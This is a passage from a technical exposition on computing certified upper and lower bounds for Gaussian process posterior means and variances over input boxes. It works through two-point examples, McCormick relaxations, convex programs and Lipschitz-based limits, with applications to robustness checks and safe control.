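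Over T = [0, 0.5], the low-noise mean rises smoothly from 1.0009 to 1.3495, while its constant bounds are 0.2565 and 2.1455. These bounds are loose because the weights multiply the variation in each kernel value, about 0.1 over the box, by 9.30 and 10.35, and the sign rule combines the worst cases for both terms. With a noise variance of 0.1, the range certified by the constant bounds is 0.078 wide, practically the same as the true range.

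Lines in the squared distance give much tighter bounds, 0.9948 and 1.3662. For the lower bound, the two terms contribute 4.37 x² and −4.97 x², which mostly cancel when the parabolas are added, before any minimisation. The errors of the lines don't cancel, because the sign rule puts every line on the pessimistic side. On the wider box [0, 1], the line bounds are 0.8246 and 1.5419, while the true range is [1.0009, 1.3705]. Every method that bounds the kernel terms separately has this weakness, because the weights multiply the remaining errors.

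Jones and colleagues encountered nearly singular kernel matrices in their search for good designs, because later experiments tend to fall close to earlier ones and two nearby inputs give nearly identical columns. They found the near-singularity usually manageable when computing predictions but troublesome when computing bounds. They set the smallest singular values to zero, which changes the predictor slightly, so the bounds then hold for the modified predictor.

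### McCormick relaxations

General-purpose optimisation software bounds the mean in a different way, by building a convex function below the formula and a concave function above it, one operation at a time. These functions are called McCormick relaxations. A local solver can reliably minimise the convex function, which gives a lower bound on the mean. The highest possible convex function below the formula and the lowest possible concave function above it are called envelopes.

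Schweidtmann and colleagues apply this to the GP equations. For a squared exponential kernel term, the steps are as follows.

1. Each squared difference (x_j − x_ij)² is convex, so it is its own lower relaxation. The chord between the two ends of the interval is its upper relaxation. Adding over the coordinates, with the lengthscales, gives the squared distance D(x) and a linear function D̄(x) that is never below it.
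2. The kernel exp(−D/2) decreases as D grows. The convex lower relaxation is therefore exp(−D̄(x)/2). The concave upper relaxation is the chord of the kernel, evaluated at D(x).
3. Multiplying by a weight applies the sign rule, and adding the N terms gives relaxations of the mean.

For a term with a negative weight, the lower bound from this procedure equals the chord in the squared distance. The two methods differ for positive weights, where McCormick's rules replace D by the larger D̄ to make the result convex in x. If a one-dimensional box is centred on the training input, D̄ is constant, and the relaxation is flat at the smallest kernel value in the box. By contrast, a tangent in the squared distance peaks at the training input, as the kernel does. The sum of such tangents may be concave in x, but it can still be minimised exactly because the coordinates separate.

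The table compares the methods on the two examples, with the McCormick relaxations minimised and maximised exactly.

| Model | T | True range | Constants | Lines in D | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 0 and 1, noise variance 0.1 | [0, 0.5] | 0.9414 to 1.0343 | 0.8725 to 1.1031 | 0.9332 to 1.0361 | 0.9414 to 1.0361 |
| Inputs 0 and 0.1, noise variance 0.0001 | [0, 0.5] | 1.0009 to 1.3495 | 0.2565 to 2.1455 | 0.9948 to 1.3662 | 0.8679 to 1.5270 |
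| Inputs 0 and 0.1, noise variance 0.0001 | [0, 1] | 1.0009 to 1.3705 | −2.3956 to 4.7125 | 0.8246 to 1.5419 | 0.0437 to 2.4312 |

In the first row, the McCormick lower bound is exact, because the relaxation equals the mean at both ends of the interval and the minimum is at one of them. In the other two rows, the large weights multiply the difference between D̄ and D, and the McCormick bounds are much looser than the lines. Tang and colleagues also note that solvers typically replace the convex relaxation with its tangent at the middle of the box, which makes the problem linear and easier to solve but widens the gap. In the first row, this lowers the McCormick bound from 0.9414 to 0.9332, the same value the midpoint tangents give.

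McCormick relaxations are more general than the parabola method. A GP is often one part of a larger model with other equations and constraints, and the same rules relax all of them. The parabola method works only when the coordinates vary independently, so a constraint linking two inputs would rule out the closed-form minimum.

The problem's formulation also matters. In a full-space formulation, each squared distance and kernel value is a variable with its own equation. For minimising the mean with d inputs and N training points, Schweidtmann and colleagues count 2d + 2N + 2 variables and d + 2N + 2 equations, or 506 variables and 504 equations for two inputs and 250 training points. Their reduced-space formulation substitutes the equations into one another and leaves only the two inputs as variables. They note that the same nonlinear factor is then more likely to appear several times, which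 can weaken the relaxations.

### Treating important terms more carefully

Most training inputs have little effect on the mean in a small box, and Tang and colleagues use this in their lower bound. They score each term of the mean by the largest value of |α_i| k(x, x_i) over the box, which they compute directly at the point of the box nearest x_i. They bound each term scoring at least 0.01 with a chain of tangents and chords, and each remaining term with a constant. Their tests with the squared exponential kernel used six segments per chain.

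The chains follow the kernel more closely than single lines do, but their sum no longer separates into one parabola per coordinate. To minimise it, a solver must choose a segment for each important term while enforcing the exact relation between x and each squared distance. This problem is non-convex, but much smaller than it would be if every term used a chain.

The constant bounds on an unimportant term are less than 0.01 apart. The authors caution that 500 such terms could together loosen the bound by up to 5. The 0.01 threshold is in the units of the output, so rescaling the output changes which terms count as important.

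### Prior means and several outputs

A constant prior mean μ contributes the same term μ to the posterior mean at every input, so it shifts both bounds by μ without loosening them. It also changes the weights to α = S(y − μ), which are smaller if μ is close to the data. In the two-point example, a prior mean of 0.8 reduces both weights from 0.5860 to 0.1172 and the gap between the constant bounds from 0.0689 to 0.0138. The predictions change too, so the tighter bounds are for a different model.

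A linear prior mean adds a multiple of x_j to each parabola, so the closed-form minimum still applies. Any other prior mean needs its own bounds over T. Adding these bounds to those on the kernel sum is sound but brings back the dependency problem, because the two parts may reach their extremes at different points.

When a GP predicts several outputs, each output has its own weights, and the sign rule applies to each output separately. If the model shares information between outputs, the sum for one output runs over the training data of all of them. A requirement on a combination of outputs is easier to prove if the weights are combined first. Suppose one output has training values 1 and 1, another has 1 and 0.5, and the requirement concerns the sum of the two outputs. The exact ranges of the two means over T are [0.9414, 1.0343] and [0.7757, 0.9054], and adding them gives [1.7171, 1.9397].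 Adding the weights first gives a single sum with weights 1.5321 and 0.5189. The line bounds on that sum are 1.8001 and 1.8868, and its exact range is [1.8100, 1.8785].

### Testing δ-robustness

These bounds are enough to test whether a regression model is δ-robust at x₀ in the sense of Patanè and colleagues, meaning that the mean stays within δ of m(x₀) throughout T. With certified bounds L and U on the mean over T, a sufficient condition is

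L ≥ m(x₀) − δ and U ≤ m(x₀) + δ

The smallest δ that the bounds can certify is the larger of m(x₀) − L and U − m(x₀). For x₀ = 0 in the two-point example, this is 0.1617 with constant bounds and 0.0947 with linear bounds, while the true largest deviation is 0.0929. Only the linear bounds can therefore certify δ = 0.1.

The definition uses only the mean because the mean is the model's prediction, and under a Gaussian distribution it is the best single guess when errors in either direction are equally bad. Because the definition ignores the variance, a model can pass the test where its predictions are very uncertain. In the two-point example, the mean is below 10⁻¹⁷ throughout T = [10, 10.5], which is far from both training inputs, so the model is δ-robust there for almost any δ. The posterior variance there is practically 1, the same as the prior variance.

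## Bounding the posterior variance

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a quadratic form. Let r be the column of the N kernel values r_i = k(x, x_i), which earlier formulas called k_x. Then

v(x) = k(x, x) − rᵀ S r = k(x, x) − Σ_i Σ_j S_ij r_i r_j

The mean is a weighted sum of N kernel values, so an error in one value affects only one term. In the variance, the same error affects every product of kernel values that contains that value. The coefficients S_ij are also both positive and negative, and large terms must cancel for v to fall between 0 and the prior variance.

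The two-point example shows how much depends on this cancellation. Over T = [0, 0.5], r_1 = k(x, 0) lies in [0.8825, 1] and r_2 = k(x, 1) lies in [0.6065, 0.8825], and

v = 1 − 1.3062 (r_1² + r_2²) + 1.4405 r_1 r_2

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and adds the results. The largest squares, 1 and 0.7788, and the smallest product, 0.5353, give a lower bound of −0.552. The smallest squares and the largest product give an upper bound of 0.773. The true range is [0.0811, 0.0873], so the interval is about 200 times wider than it should be, and its lower end is worse than the obvious bound of 0.

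Interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds on the variance when the noise is low. With training inputs 0 and 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the entries of S are 98.5 and −98.0. The resulting interval over the same T is [−36.3, 36.4], although the true variance never exceeds 0.021.

Bounding the kernel with straight lines instead of constants helps here, as it did for the mean. *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019) substitutes linear bounds on the kernel into the variance formula. This gives a quadratic in the distances from x to the training inputs, whose extremes can be found from its derivatives. Cardelli and colleagues note that a similar analytic bound is possible, but they found it more efficient in practice to solve a convex optimisation problem.

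### The upper bound as a convex program

The variance is largest where rᵀ S r is smallest. Because S is positive semi-definite, rᵀ S r is convex in r, and standard software can reliably minimise it over a convex set. But the N entries of r must be the kernel values of a single input x, and as x moves through T, r traces out a curved set that is not convex. A convex program therefore has to search a larger, convex set that contains it. The minimum over the larger set is no higher than the true minimum, so the resulting upper bound on the variance is sound.

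The simplest larger set lets each kernel value vary independently between its own limits. In the example, the minimum of rᵀ S r is 0.7268, at r_1 = 0.8825 and r_2 = 0.6065, and the bound on the variance is 0.273. This is much tighter than 0.773, because the program no longer uses one value of r_1 in the square and another in the product. It still combines kernel values from two different inputs, r_1 at x = 0.5 and r_2 at x = 0.

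Patanè and colleagues tie the kernel values together by making x a variable of the program. The other variables are the kernel values r_i, the quantities φ_i that stand for φ(x, x_i), and the pieces φ_ij that each coordinate j contributes to φ_i. The program minimises rᵀ S r subject to the following constraints, for every training input i and coordinate j:

a_i + b_i φ_i ≤ r_i ≤ a′_i + b′_i φ_i

p_ij + q_ij x_j ≤ φ_ij ≤ p′_ij + q′_ij x_j

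φ_i = Σ_j φ_ij, with x in T

The first line bounds the kernel between the lower and upper lines from the earlier section. The second line bounds each coordinate's term φ_ij in the same way. For the squared exponential kernel, φ_ij is the squared difference (x_j − x_ij)² / ℓ_j², which lies above its tangents and below its chord. The second line is needed because the first alone would leave a non-convex set. For instance, the constraint r_1 ≥ 0.9981 − 0.4697 x² from the example describes the region above a concave curve, which is not convex. With both lines, all the constraints are linear, and the objective is convex. If the minimum is q, then k(x, x) − q is an upper bound on the variance for kernels with constant prior variance.

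In the example, the squared distance to the training input 0 is x², which is at most 0.5 x on T. The squared distance to the training input 1 is (x − 1)², which is at most 1 − 1.5 x. Substituting these into the tangents gives

r_1 ≥ 0.9981 − 0.2349 x

r_2 ≥ 0.5944 + 0.5487 x

Making both kernel values small lowers the objective, but r_1 is small only for large x and r_2 only for small x. The minimum is at an intermediate point, x = 0.267, where r_1 = 0.9353, r_2 = 0.7412 and rᵀ S r = 0.8617. The certified upper bound is therefore 0.138, about half the bound from the independent limits.

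Most of the remaining gap comes from requiring the set of allowed r to be convex, not from the choice of lines. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, the pair (r_1, r_2) follows a bowed curve from (1, 0.6065) to (0.8825, 0.8825). Any convex set that contains the curve also contains the straight segment between its ends, and on that segment the formula for the variance reaches 0.128. No program with this objective and a convex set of allowed r can therefore give an upper bound below 0.128 on the whole of T. The segment gets closer to the curve as T gets smaller.

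The solution also gives an input, x = 0.267, at which to check the bound. The actual variance there is 0.0830, so the true maximum over T lies between 0.0830 and 0.138. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) uses the inputs at which its programs reach their extremes as candidates for the true extremes.

### Variations on the program

If the prior variance k(x, x) changes with x, as it does for the linear kernel, the upper bound has to use its maximum over T and the lower bound its minimum. These bounds are sound, but they bring back the dependency problem, since the prior variance and rᵀ S r may reach their extremes at different points.

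The formula for v also assumes a known prior mean. Franey, Ranjan and Chipman (2010), in *Branch and Bound Algorithms for Maximizing Expected Improvement Functions*, use a constant mean estimated from the data, which adds a term to the variance. In the notation used here, with **1** for a column of ones, the extra term is

(1 − **1**ᵀ S r)² / (**1**ᵀ S **1**)

The extra term is never negative, so an upper bound that leaves it out can be too low. In the two-point example, the term is about 0.001 at x = 0.5, but it approaches 0.853 far from the data, so the variance approaches 1.853 rather than 1. The variance with this term included is still concave in r, because the term's curvature never exceeds that of rᵀ S r. Computing the upper bound is therefore still a convex program, with a modified objective.

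Cardelli and colleagues need a different variance, that of the difference f(x) − f(x₀) between the function's values at x and at a fixed test input x₀. They minimise

rᵀ S r + 2 r₀ − 2 cᵀ S r

where r₀ stands for k(x, x₀) and c is the column of kernel values k(x₀, x_i). The added terms are linear, so the problem is still convex. In the example with x₀ = 0, the difference between f(0.5) and f(0) has a variance of 0.0708. The separate variances, 0.0873 and 0.0869, add up to 0.174, which is much larger because nearby values of the function tend to err in the same direction.

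### The lower bound and why it is harder

The variance is smallest where rᵀ S r, a convex function of r, is largest. The maximum lies at a corner of the allowed set, but a local search can stop at any corner that is better than its neighbours, and there may be many of these. If each kernel value varies independently, the allowed set is a box with 2ᴺ corners, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 training inputs. With two training inputs, the largest value of rᵀ S r among the four corners is 1.0523, at r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 0.8825, which gives a lower bound of −0.052 on the variance. Patanè and colleagues point out that this maximisation problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as N grows.

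They therefore settle for a bound on the maximum, adapting a method that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986. The allowed set is the same as in the upper-bound program, where linear constraints relate x, φ and r. The method has four steps.

1. Rotate the kernel values. Let u_1, …, u_N be the eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_N, and define z_i = u_iᵀ r. Then rᵀ S r = Σ_i λ_i z_i², a sum of squares without products.
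2. Find the range of each z_i. Since z_i is a linear function of r, one linear program gives its minimum L_i over the allowed set and another gives its maximum U_i.
3. Replace each square by its chord. Between L_i and U_i, z_i² is at most (L_i + U_i) z_i − L_i U_i.
4. Maximise Σ_i λ_i [(L_i + U_i) z_i − L_i U_i] over the allowed set. This is one last linear program, and the prior variance minus its maximum is a lower bound on v.

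Software solves linear programs exactly and quickly, and the whole procedure needs 2N + 1 of them.

In the two-point example, the eigenvectors of S give z_1 = (r_1 + r_2)/√2 with eigenvalue 0.5860 and z_2 = (r_1 − r_2)/√2 with eigenvalue 2.0265. The four linear programs give ranges of [1.1261, 1.2851] for z_1 and [−0.0175, 0.3075] for z_2. The chords are

z_1² ≤ 2.4112 z_1 − 1.4471

z_2² ≤ 0.2900 z_2 + 0.0054

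The last linear program has a maximum of 0.9865, so the variance is at least 0.0135 throughout T. The true minimum is 0.0811.

The solution of that last program has r_1 = 1.029, but no value of this kernel exceeds 1. The lines bounding the kernel and the squared distance are each valid, but together they allow impossible values near the edge of the box. Adding the constant limits on r_1 and r_2 as constraints removes these values and raises the lower bound to 0.0307. The constant limits do not improve the upper bound, because its solution already satisfies them.

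The chords cause much of the remaining gap. A chord exceeds λ_i z_i² by at most λ_i (U_i − L_i)²/4, which is 0.004 for z_1 and 0.054 for z_2. The coordinate with the large eigenvalue is the difference between the two kernel values. An eigenvalue of S can be as large as 1/σ_n², so the error can be large when the noise is low and training inputs are close together. For example, with training inputs 0 and 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the larger eigenvalue is 196.6.

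Patanè and colleagues show that both variance bounds still converge to the true extremes as the box shrinks, provided that the bounds on φ converge too.

### A floor set by the noise

Zero is always a valid lower bound on the variance, so it is useful to check whether the optimisation gives a higher one. If the measurements are noisy, a lower bound above zero is available without optimisation.

Let c = k(x, x) be the prior variance at x. The function's value at a training input x_i equals (r_i / c) f(x) plus a remainder that is independent of f(x). Suppose someone also told us all the remainders. Subtracting them from the data would leave N measurements of f(x), each scaled by r_i / c and each with independent noise of variance σ_n². Such measurements combine simply, because the reciprocals of their variances add up. The variance of f(x) would be

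1 / (1/c + Σ_i r_i² / (c² σ_n²)) = c² σ_n² / (c σ_n² + Σ_i r_i²)

Extra information cannot raise the variance of a Gaussian prediction, so the actual posterior variance is at least this large. To turn the formula into a lower bound over T, we need only an upper bound on the sum of the squared kernel values.

In the example, the largest values of r_1 and r_2 are 1 and 0.8825, so the sum of their squares is at most 1.7788 and the variance is at least 0.1/1.8788 = 0.0532. The square of a squared exponential kernel is another squared exponential kernel, so the chord method used for the mean also bounds this sum. It reduces the upper bound on the sum to 1.5774, which raises the lower bound on the variance to 0.0596. The new lower bound is closer to the true minimum of 0.0811 than the eigenvector method's bound.

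The floor does well in this comparison because there are only two training inputs. If |r_i| ≤ c for every i, the floor is at least c σ_n² / (σ_n² + N c), the variance after N direct measurements of f(x). The floor falls roughly as σ_n²/N when all the data are close to x. Without noise it is zero, as it should be, because the variance at a noise-free training input is zero.

Far from the data, another simple bound is better. No rᵀ S r exceeds the largest eigenvalue of S times Σ_i r_i², so

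v(x) ≥ k(x, x) − λ_max Σ_i r_i²

In the two-point model, the sum of squares is at most 0.0184 over T = [3, 3.5]. This gives a lower bound of 0.963 on the posterior variance, compared with 0.844 from the noise floor and a true minimum of 0.978. Near the data, the sum-of-squares bound is negative and therefore useless, so a program can calculate both bounds and keep the larger.

### Upper bounds from part of the data

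Adding a measurement at an input z to a GP changes the posterior variance at x from v(x) to

v(x) − c(x, z)² / (v(z) + σ_n²)

where c(x, z) is the posterior covariance between the values at x and z before the new measurement. The subtracted term is never negative, so more data never raises the variance. Any subset of the training data therefore gives a valid upper bound on the variance from the full set. With a single training input,

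v(x) ≤ k(x, x) − k(x, x_i)² / (k(x_i, x_i) + σ_n²)

For a kernel that decreases with distance, this bound is largest over T at the point farthest from x_i. In the example, the training input 0 gives 1 − 0.7788/1.1 = 0.292, and the training input 1 gives 0.666. The first is only slightly looser than the bound of 0.273 obtained by minimising rᵀ S r with independent limits on both kernel values.

Minimising rᵀ S r with no limits on r_i gives the quadratic form for the data without training input i, so a subset bound is a convex program with some of its constraints removed. In the low-noise example, with training inputs 0 and 0.1, the minimum of the program with independent limits has r_1 = k(x, 0) strictly inside its interval, so the limits on r_1 have no effect. The resulting bound is 0.148, the same as the bound from the training input 0.1 alone, whereas interval arithmetic gave 36.4.

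Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, extend the idea to groups of nearby points. Suppose that n training inputs lie within a distance ρ of x and that the kernel depends only on distance and decreases with it. Writing k(ρ) for the kernel at distance ρ, they prove that

v(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + σ_n²/n)

One way to derive the formula is to condition f(x) on only the average of the n measurements. The average's covariance with f(x) is at least k(ρ), and its variance is at most k(0) + σ_n²/n because averaging divides the noise variance by n. For the bound to hold over a region T, n must count only the training inputs within ρ of every point in T. If the lengthscales differ between coordinates, an ellipsoid replaces the ball.

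A larger ρ can bring more data into the ball, but the formula treats every point in it as if it lay at the full distance ρ from x. With ρ = 0.5, a lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the bound is 0.292 with one point in the ball and 0.229 with ten. It stays above 0.221 however many points the ball contains, although the actual variance could be far smaller if the points surrounded x. Lederer and colleagues also prove a looser bound that requires only a limit on how fast the kernel changes.

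A bound that uses all the data is not always tighter. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) considers noise-free measurements on a grid whose points are within τ of every input. It bounds the variance everywhere by

2 L_k τ + 2 N L_k τ ‖K⁻¹‖ max k

where L_k limits how fast the kernel changes. With measurements at 0 and 1, the region [0, 1] and the kernel of the two-point example, τ is 0.5 and the formula gives 3.7, well above the prior variance of 1. The nearest measurement alone gives 0.221. A finer grid reduces τ but increases both N and ‖K⁻¹‖, because neighbouring measurements become nearly identical.

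Dropping data is a special case of predicting with the wrong weights. Suppose we predict f(x) by wᵀ y for some column of weights w. The expected squared error under the model is

k(x, x) − 2 wᵀ r + wᵀ (K + σ_n² I) w

This expression is smallest at the GP's weights, w = S r, where it equals v(x), so any other w gives an upper bound. If w stays fixed over T, the bound is linear in the kernel values, and the sign rule and the lines from the previous section apply directly. A natural choice for w is the GP's weights at the centre of the box. In the example, the weights at x = 0.25 are 0.7224 and 0.2879, and they give an upper bound of 0.145, close to the 0.138 from the quadratic program.

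The table compares the bounds for the two-point example over T = [0, 0.5]. A dash means the method bounds only the other side.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.0811 | 0.0873 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.552 | 0.773 |
| Independent limits on the kernel values | −0.052 | 0.273 |
| Linear constraints tied to x | 0.0135 | 0.138 |
| The same, with the constant limits added | 0.0307 | 0.138 |
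| Noise floor | 0.0596 | – |
| Training input 0 alone | – | 0.292 |
| Weights fixed at x = 0.25 | – | 0.145 |

### Which bound a claim needs

A safety requirement might be that m(x) + 2√v(x), the mean plus two posterior standard deviations, stays below 1.8 throughout T. Proving this requires an upper bound on the variance. In the example, the true maximum of m(x) + 2√v(x) is 1.625. Combining the upper bound of 1.0361 on the mean with the upper bound of 0.138 on the variance gives 1.780, which proves the requirement. Using the variance bound from one training input instead gives 2.117, which is too large to prove it. The certified variance is 58% above the true maximum, but taking the square root reduces this excess to 26% for the standard deviation. If the requirement concerns a new noisy measurement, the noise variance of 0.1 adds to both the certified and the true maximum variance, and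 the certified standard deviation is then only 13% too large.

Lederer and colleagues say that the error bounds used in safe control depend mainly on the posterior variance. Underestimating the variance would understate the possible error, while overestimating it only makes the controller more cautious.

Optimisation under a safety constraint can use both bounds. Schweidtmann and colleagues fitted GPs to 78 experiments on a chemical reaction and searched for the settings with the highest expected output, subject to an impurity below 5% with a probability of at least 95%. They wrote the constraint as m + 1.96 √v ≤ 5, which is stricter than necessary because a one-sided probability of 95% needs a factor of only 1.645. At the best settings they found, the predicted impurity was 4.2% with a variance of 0.17, which put the constraint at its limit. A solver needs the upper bound on the variance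 to accept a whole box of settings as safe, and the lower bound to discard a box by showing that m + 1.96 √v exceeds 5 everywhere in it. None of the solvers they tried closed the optimality gap within 24 hours.

Jones and colleagues' search for the maximum expected improvement also relies on the upper bound. Franey and colleagues designed similar searches to find a function's minimum and maximum together and to trace a contour. In their experiments, however, they estimated the bounds on the mean and standard deviation from the values at points inside each box. This version usually found better points than a genetic algorithm. On one test function with ten initial experiments, it reached an average expected improvement of 9.85, compared with 7.05 for the genetic algorithm. But the largest sampled value can be below the true maximum, so the search could discard the box that contains the best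 point. They left a version with proper bounds to future work.

Some systems reject an input as unfamiliar if its posterior variance exceeds a threshold. A lower bound above the threshold proves that the system rejects every input in T, and an upper bound below the threshold proves that it accepts every input in T. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-point model provably rejects all of [3, 3.5], where the variance is at least 0.963. It also provably accepts all of [0, 0.5], where even the upper bound from a single training input is 0.292.

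Cardelli and colleagues studied such defences on images of handwritten digits. For three images, they let the pixels of one patch vary by up to 0.15 and computed the ratio of the highest variance in that region to the variance at the original image. They used training sets of 100 to 2,000 images and kernels equivalent to networks with one to ten hidden layers. The ratio rose steadily with more training images, which suggests that the model became better at telling natural images from altered ones. It fell quickly with more layers, and they concluded that defences based on variance may work less well for deeper networks.

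The highest variance shows that the defence could flag at least one altered image in the region. An attacker would look for one that the defence does not flag, so a guarantee against attack requires the lowest variance.

For classifiers, the choice between the upper and lower variance bounds can depend on the mean. In a two-class GP classifier that uses the normal distribution function, a higher variance moves the class probability towards one half. To bound the lowest probability of a class over T, Patanè and colleagues therefore use the upper bound on the variance if the lower bound on the mean is zero or more, and the lower bound on the variance otherwise.

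## Bounds from one prediction and a limit on its rate of change

The methods of the last two sections bound every kernel value over the box and then combine the results. A faster method evaluates the GP once, at the centre c of T, and bounds how much the prediction can change between c and any other point of T. It calculates this bound from the kernel, which takes little more computation than the prediction itself.

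### The kernel distance

The limit relies on a distance between inputs that the kernel defines:

d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2 k(x, x′))

*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2026) describes it as the root mean squared difference between the process's values at the two inputs. For the squared exponential kernel it is σ_f √(2 − 2 exp(−D/2)), where D is the scaled squared distance between the inputs. It is about σ_f √D when the inputs are close together and never exceeds √2 σ_f.

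The corners of a box are its farthest points from the centre, so finding the largest d over T takes one evaluation. In the two-point example, c = 0.25 and both ends of T are 0.25 away, so d = √(2 − 2 exp(−0.03125)) = 0.2481. With ten inputs, each ranging over an interval of length 0.5, a corner is 0.79 from the centre and d is 0.733. The limit therefore weakens as the number of inputs grows, even if the intervals stay the same width.

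### How far the mean and the standard deviation can move

The change in the mean between c and x is

m(x) − m(c) = Σ_i α_i [k(x, x_i) − k(c, x_i)]

The right-hand side is the prior covariance between two random quantities, f(x) − f(c) and Σ_i α_i f(x_i). A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. Here these are d(x, c) and √(αᵀ K α), so

|m(x) − m(c)| ≤ √(αᵀ K α) d(x, c)

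The factor √(αᵀ K α) is the RKHS norm of the posterior mean, written ‖m‖ below. *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) proves the same inequality for every function in the RKHS. Because (K + σ_n² I) α = y, the squared norm equals αᵀy − σ_n² αᵀα, which is quick to compute once the weights α are known.

For the posterior standard deviation s = √v, the argument is geometric. Treat random quantities as points, with the root mean squared difference as the distance between them. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that without noise, s(x) is the distance from f(x) to the subspace of all weighted sums of the training values. With noise, the subspace consists of all weighted sums wᵀy of the noisy measurements. The best prediction of f(c) is one such sum. Using that sum to predict f(x) instead gives an error of at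 most s(c) + d(x, c), by the triangle inequality. The best prediction of f(x) can only do better, so s(x) ≤ s(c) + d(x, c). Swapping x and c gives the other direction, and therefore

|s(x) − s(c)| ≤ d(x, c)

This limit does not depend on the number of training points. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) derives it because earlier limits grew with the amount of data, which would have made the paper's performance guarantee meaningless.

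### The two-point example

The mean is 1.0103 at c = 0.25, and its RKHS norm is 1.0504. Over T the mean can differ from this value by at most 1.0504 × 0.2481 = 0.2606, so it lies in [0.750, 1.271]. The standard deviation is 0.2873 at c, so it lies between 0.0392 and 0.5353 over T. Squaring these bounds gives a variance in [0.0015, 0.287].

The range for the mean is 5.6 times as wide as the true range, [0.9414, 1.0343], and more than twice as wide as the range from constant kernel bounds, the option from Tang and colleagues that takes less computation. It is so wide because the inequality must hold for every function with the same norm, including one that rises as steeply as the norm allows. Near x = 0.25, the inequality allows a slope of 1.05, while the actual slope is 0.19. The direct bounds instead use the positions and weights of the individual training inputs.

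The ranking changes when the weights are large and have opposite signs. In the low-noise example with training inputs 0 and 0.1, the RKHS norm is only 1.438 because the weights partly cancel in αᵀ K α.

| Low-noise model | True range of the mean | Constants | Lines in D | One prediction and the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = [0, 0.5] | 1.0009 to 1.3495 | 0.2565 to 2.1455 | 0.9948 to 1.3662 | 0.866 to 1.580 |
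| T = [0, 1] | 1.0009 to 1.3705 | −2.3956 to 4.7125 | 0.8246 to 1.5419 | 0.652 to 2.047 |

For the variance in the original example, the upper bound of 0.287 is about as good as the 0.292 from a single training input and much looser than the 0.138 from the quadratic program. The lower bound of 0.0015 is small but positive, and it takes little extra computation once the upper bound is known. The eigenvector method gave a tighter lower bound of 0.0135 but needed five linear programs.

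The noise floor of 0.0596 is much better on this box, but it does not approach the true minimum as the box shrinks. On T = [0.24, 0.26], the floor is 0.0616, the bound from the centre is 0.0769, and the true minimum is 0.0823.

The kernel determines how quickly the bounds tighten. For the squared exponential, halving the box roughly halves d. For Matérn-1/2, d is σ_f √(2 − 2 exp(−r)), which is roughly proportional to √r when r is small, so halving the box reduces d only by a factor of about 1.4. Fiedler stresses that, in general, a kernel with a bounded slope does not guarantee that the functions in its RKHS have bounded slopes.

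### Slope limits for one box

The norm limits the slope of the mean everywhere at once. A tighter limit uses the slope inside T only. If G_j is at least as large as the size of the mean's derivative in coordinate j throughout T, then

|m(x) − m(c)| ≤ Σ_j G_j (U_j − L_j)/2

The derivative of the mean is a weighted sum of kernel derivatives, so the sign rule applies to it, as in *GP3*. For the squared exponential kernel, each term is a function of x_j multiplied by functions of the other coordinates. The coordinates vary independently over a box, so the range of each term can be computed exactly, and the only looseness comes from adding these ranges.

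In the two-point example, the slope of the mean is 0.5860 [(1 − x) exp(−(1 − x)²/2) − x exp(−x²/2)]. Over T, the first term in the brackets lies in [0.4412, 0.6065] and the second in [0, 0.4412]. The slope therefore lies in [0, 0.3554], and the mean is within 0.0889 of its value at c. This gives the range [0.9214, 1.0991], which is much narrower than the one from the norm.

Because the slope of the mean is never negative here, the mean's values at the two ends of T give its exact range. With several inputs, any coordinate whose derivative keeps one sign over the box can be fixed at one end of its interval to find the minimum and at the other end to find the maximum. This works less well for the variance, because its derivative contains products of kernel values, their slopes and the coefficients S_ij, so the cancellation problem returns.

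### Grids that do prove something

A grid of predictions gives a certificate if there is a limit on how far the mean can change between grid points. Suppose every point of the region is within τ of a grid point, and the mean changes by at most Lτ over that distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Then the largest grid value plus Lτ is an upper bound on the mean over the whole region. A modulus of continuity ω(τ) is a more general limit, which need not be proportional to τ.

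Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, compute both from the largest slope of the kernel, L_k:

mean: L = L_k √N ‖α‖

standard deviation: ω(τ) = √(2 τ L_k (1 + N ‖S‖ max k))

Here ‖α‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector and ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. In the two-point example L is 0.711, so over a distance of 0.25 the mean can move by at most 0.178, a tighter limit than the 0.261 from the RKHS norm. But in the low-noise example L is 11.9 and the limit is 2.98, compared with 0.357 from the RKHS norm, because ‖α‖ does not reflect the cancellation.

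The limit on the change in the standard deviation is weaker. In the two-point example, it is 1.24 over a distance of 0.25, although the standard deviation never exceeds 1. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) replaces this limit with √(2 L_k τ), which follows from the kernel distance and does not grow with N. This gives 0.551, while the kernel distance itself gives 0.248. The paper also derives a Lipschitz constant of the standard deviation for kernels that depend only on x − x′, which is σ_f/ℓ for the squared exponential.

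Their limit on the mean still grows with the data, at worst in proportion to N. The RKHS norm of the mean grows more slowly if the true function f is in the RKHS. The posterior mean m minimises Σ_i (g(x_i) − y_i)² + σ_n² ‖g‖² over all functions g in that space. Comparing m with f gives ‖m‖² ≤ ‖f‖² + Σ_i ε_i²/σ_n², where ε_i is the noise in measurement i. The last sum is about N, so ‖m‖ grows at most like √N.

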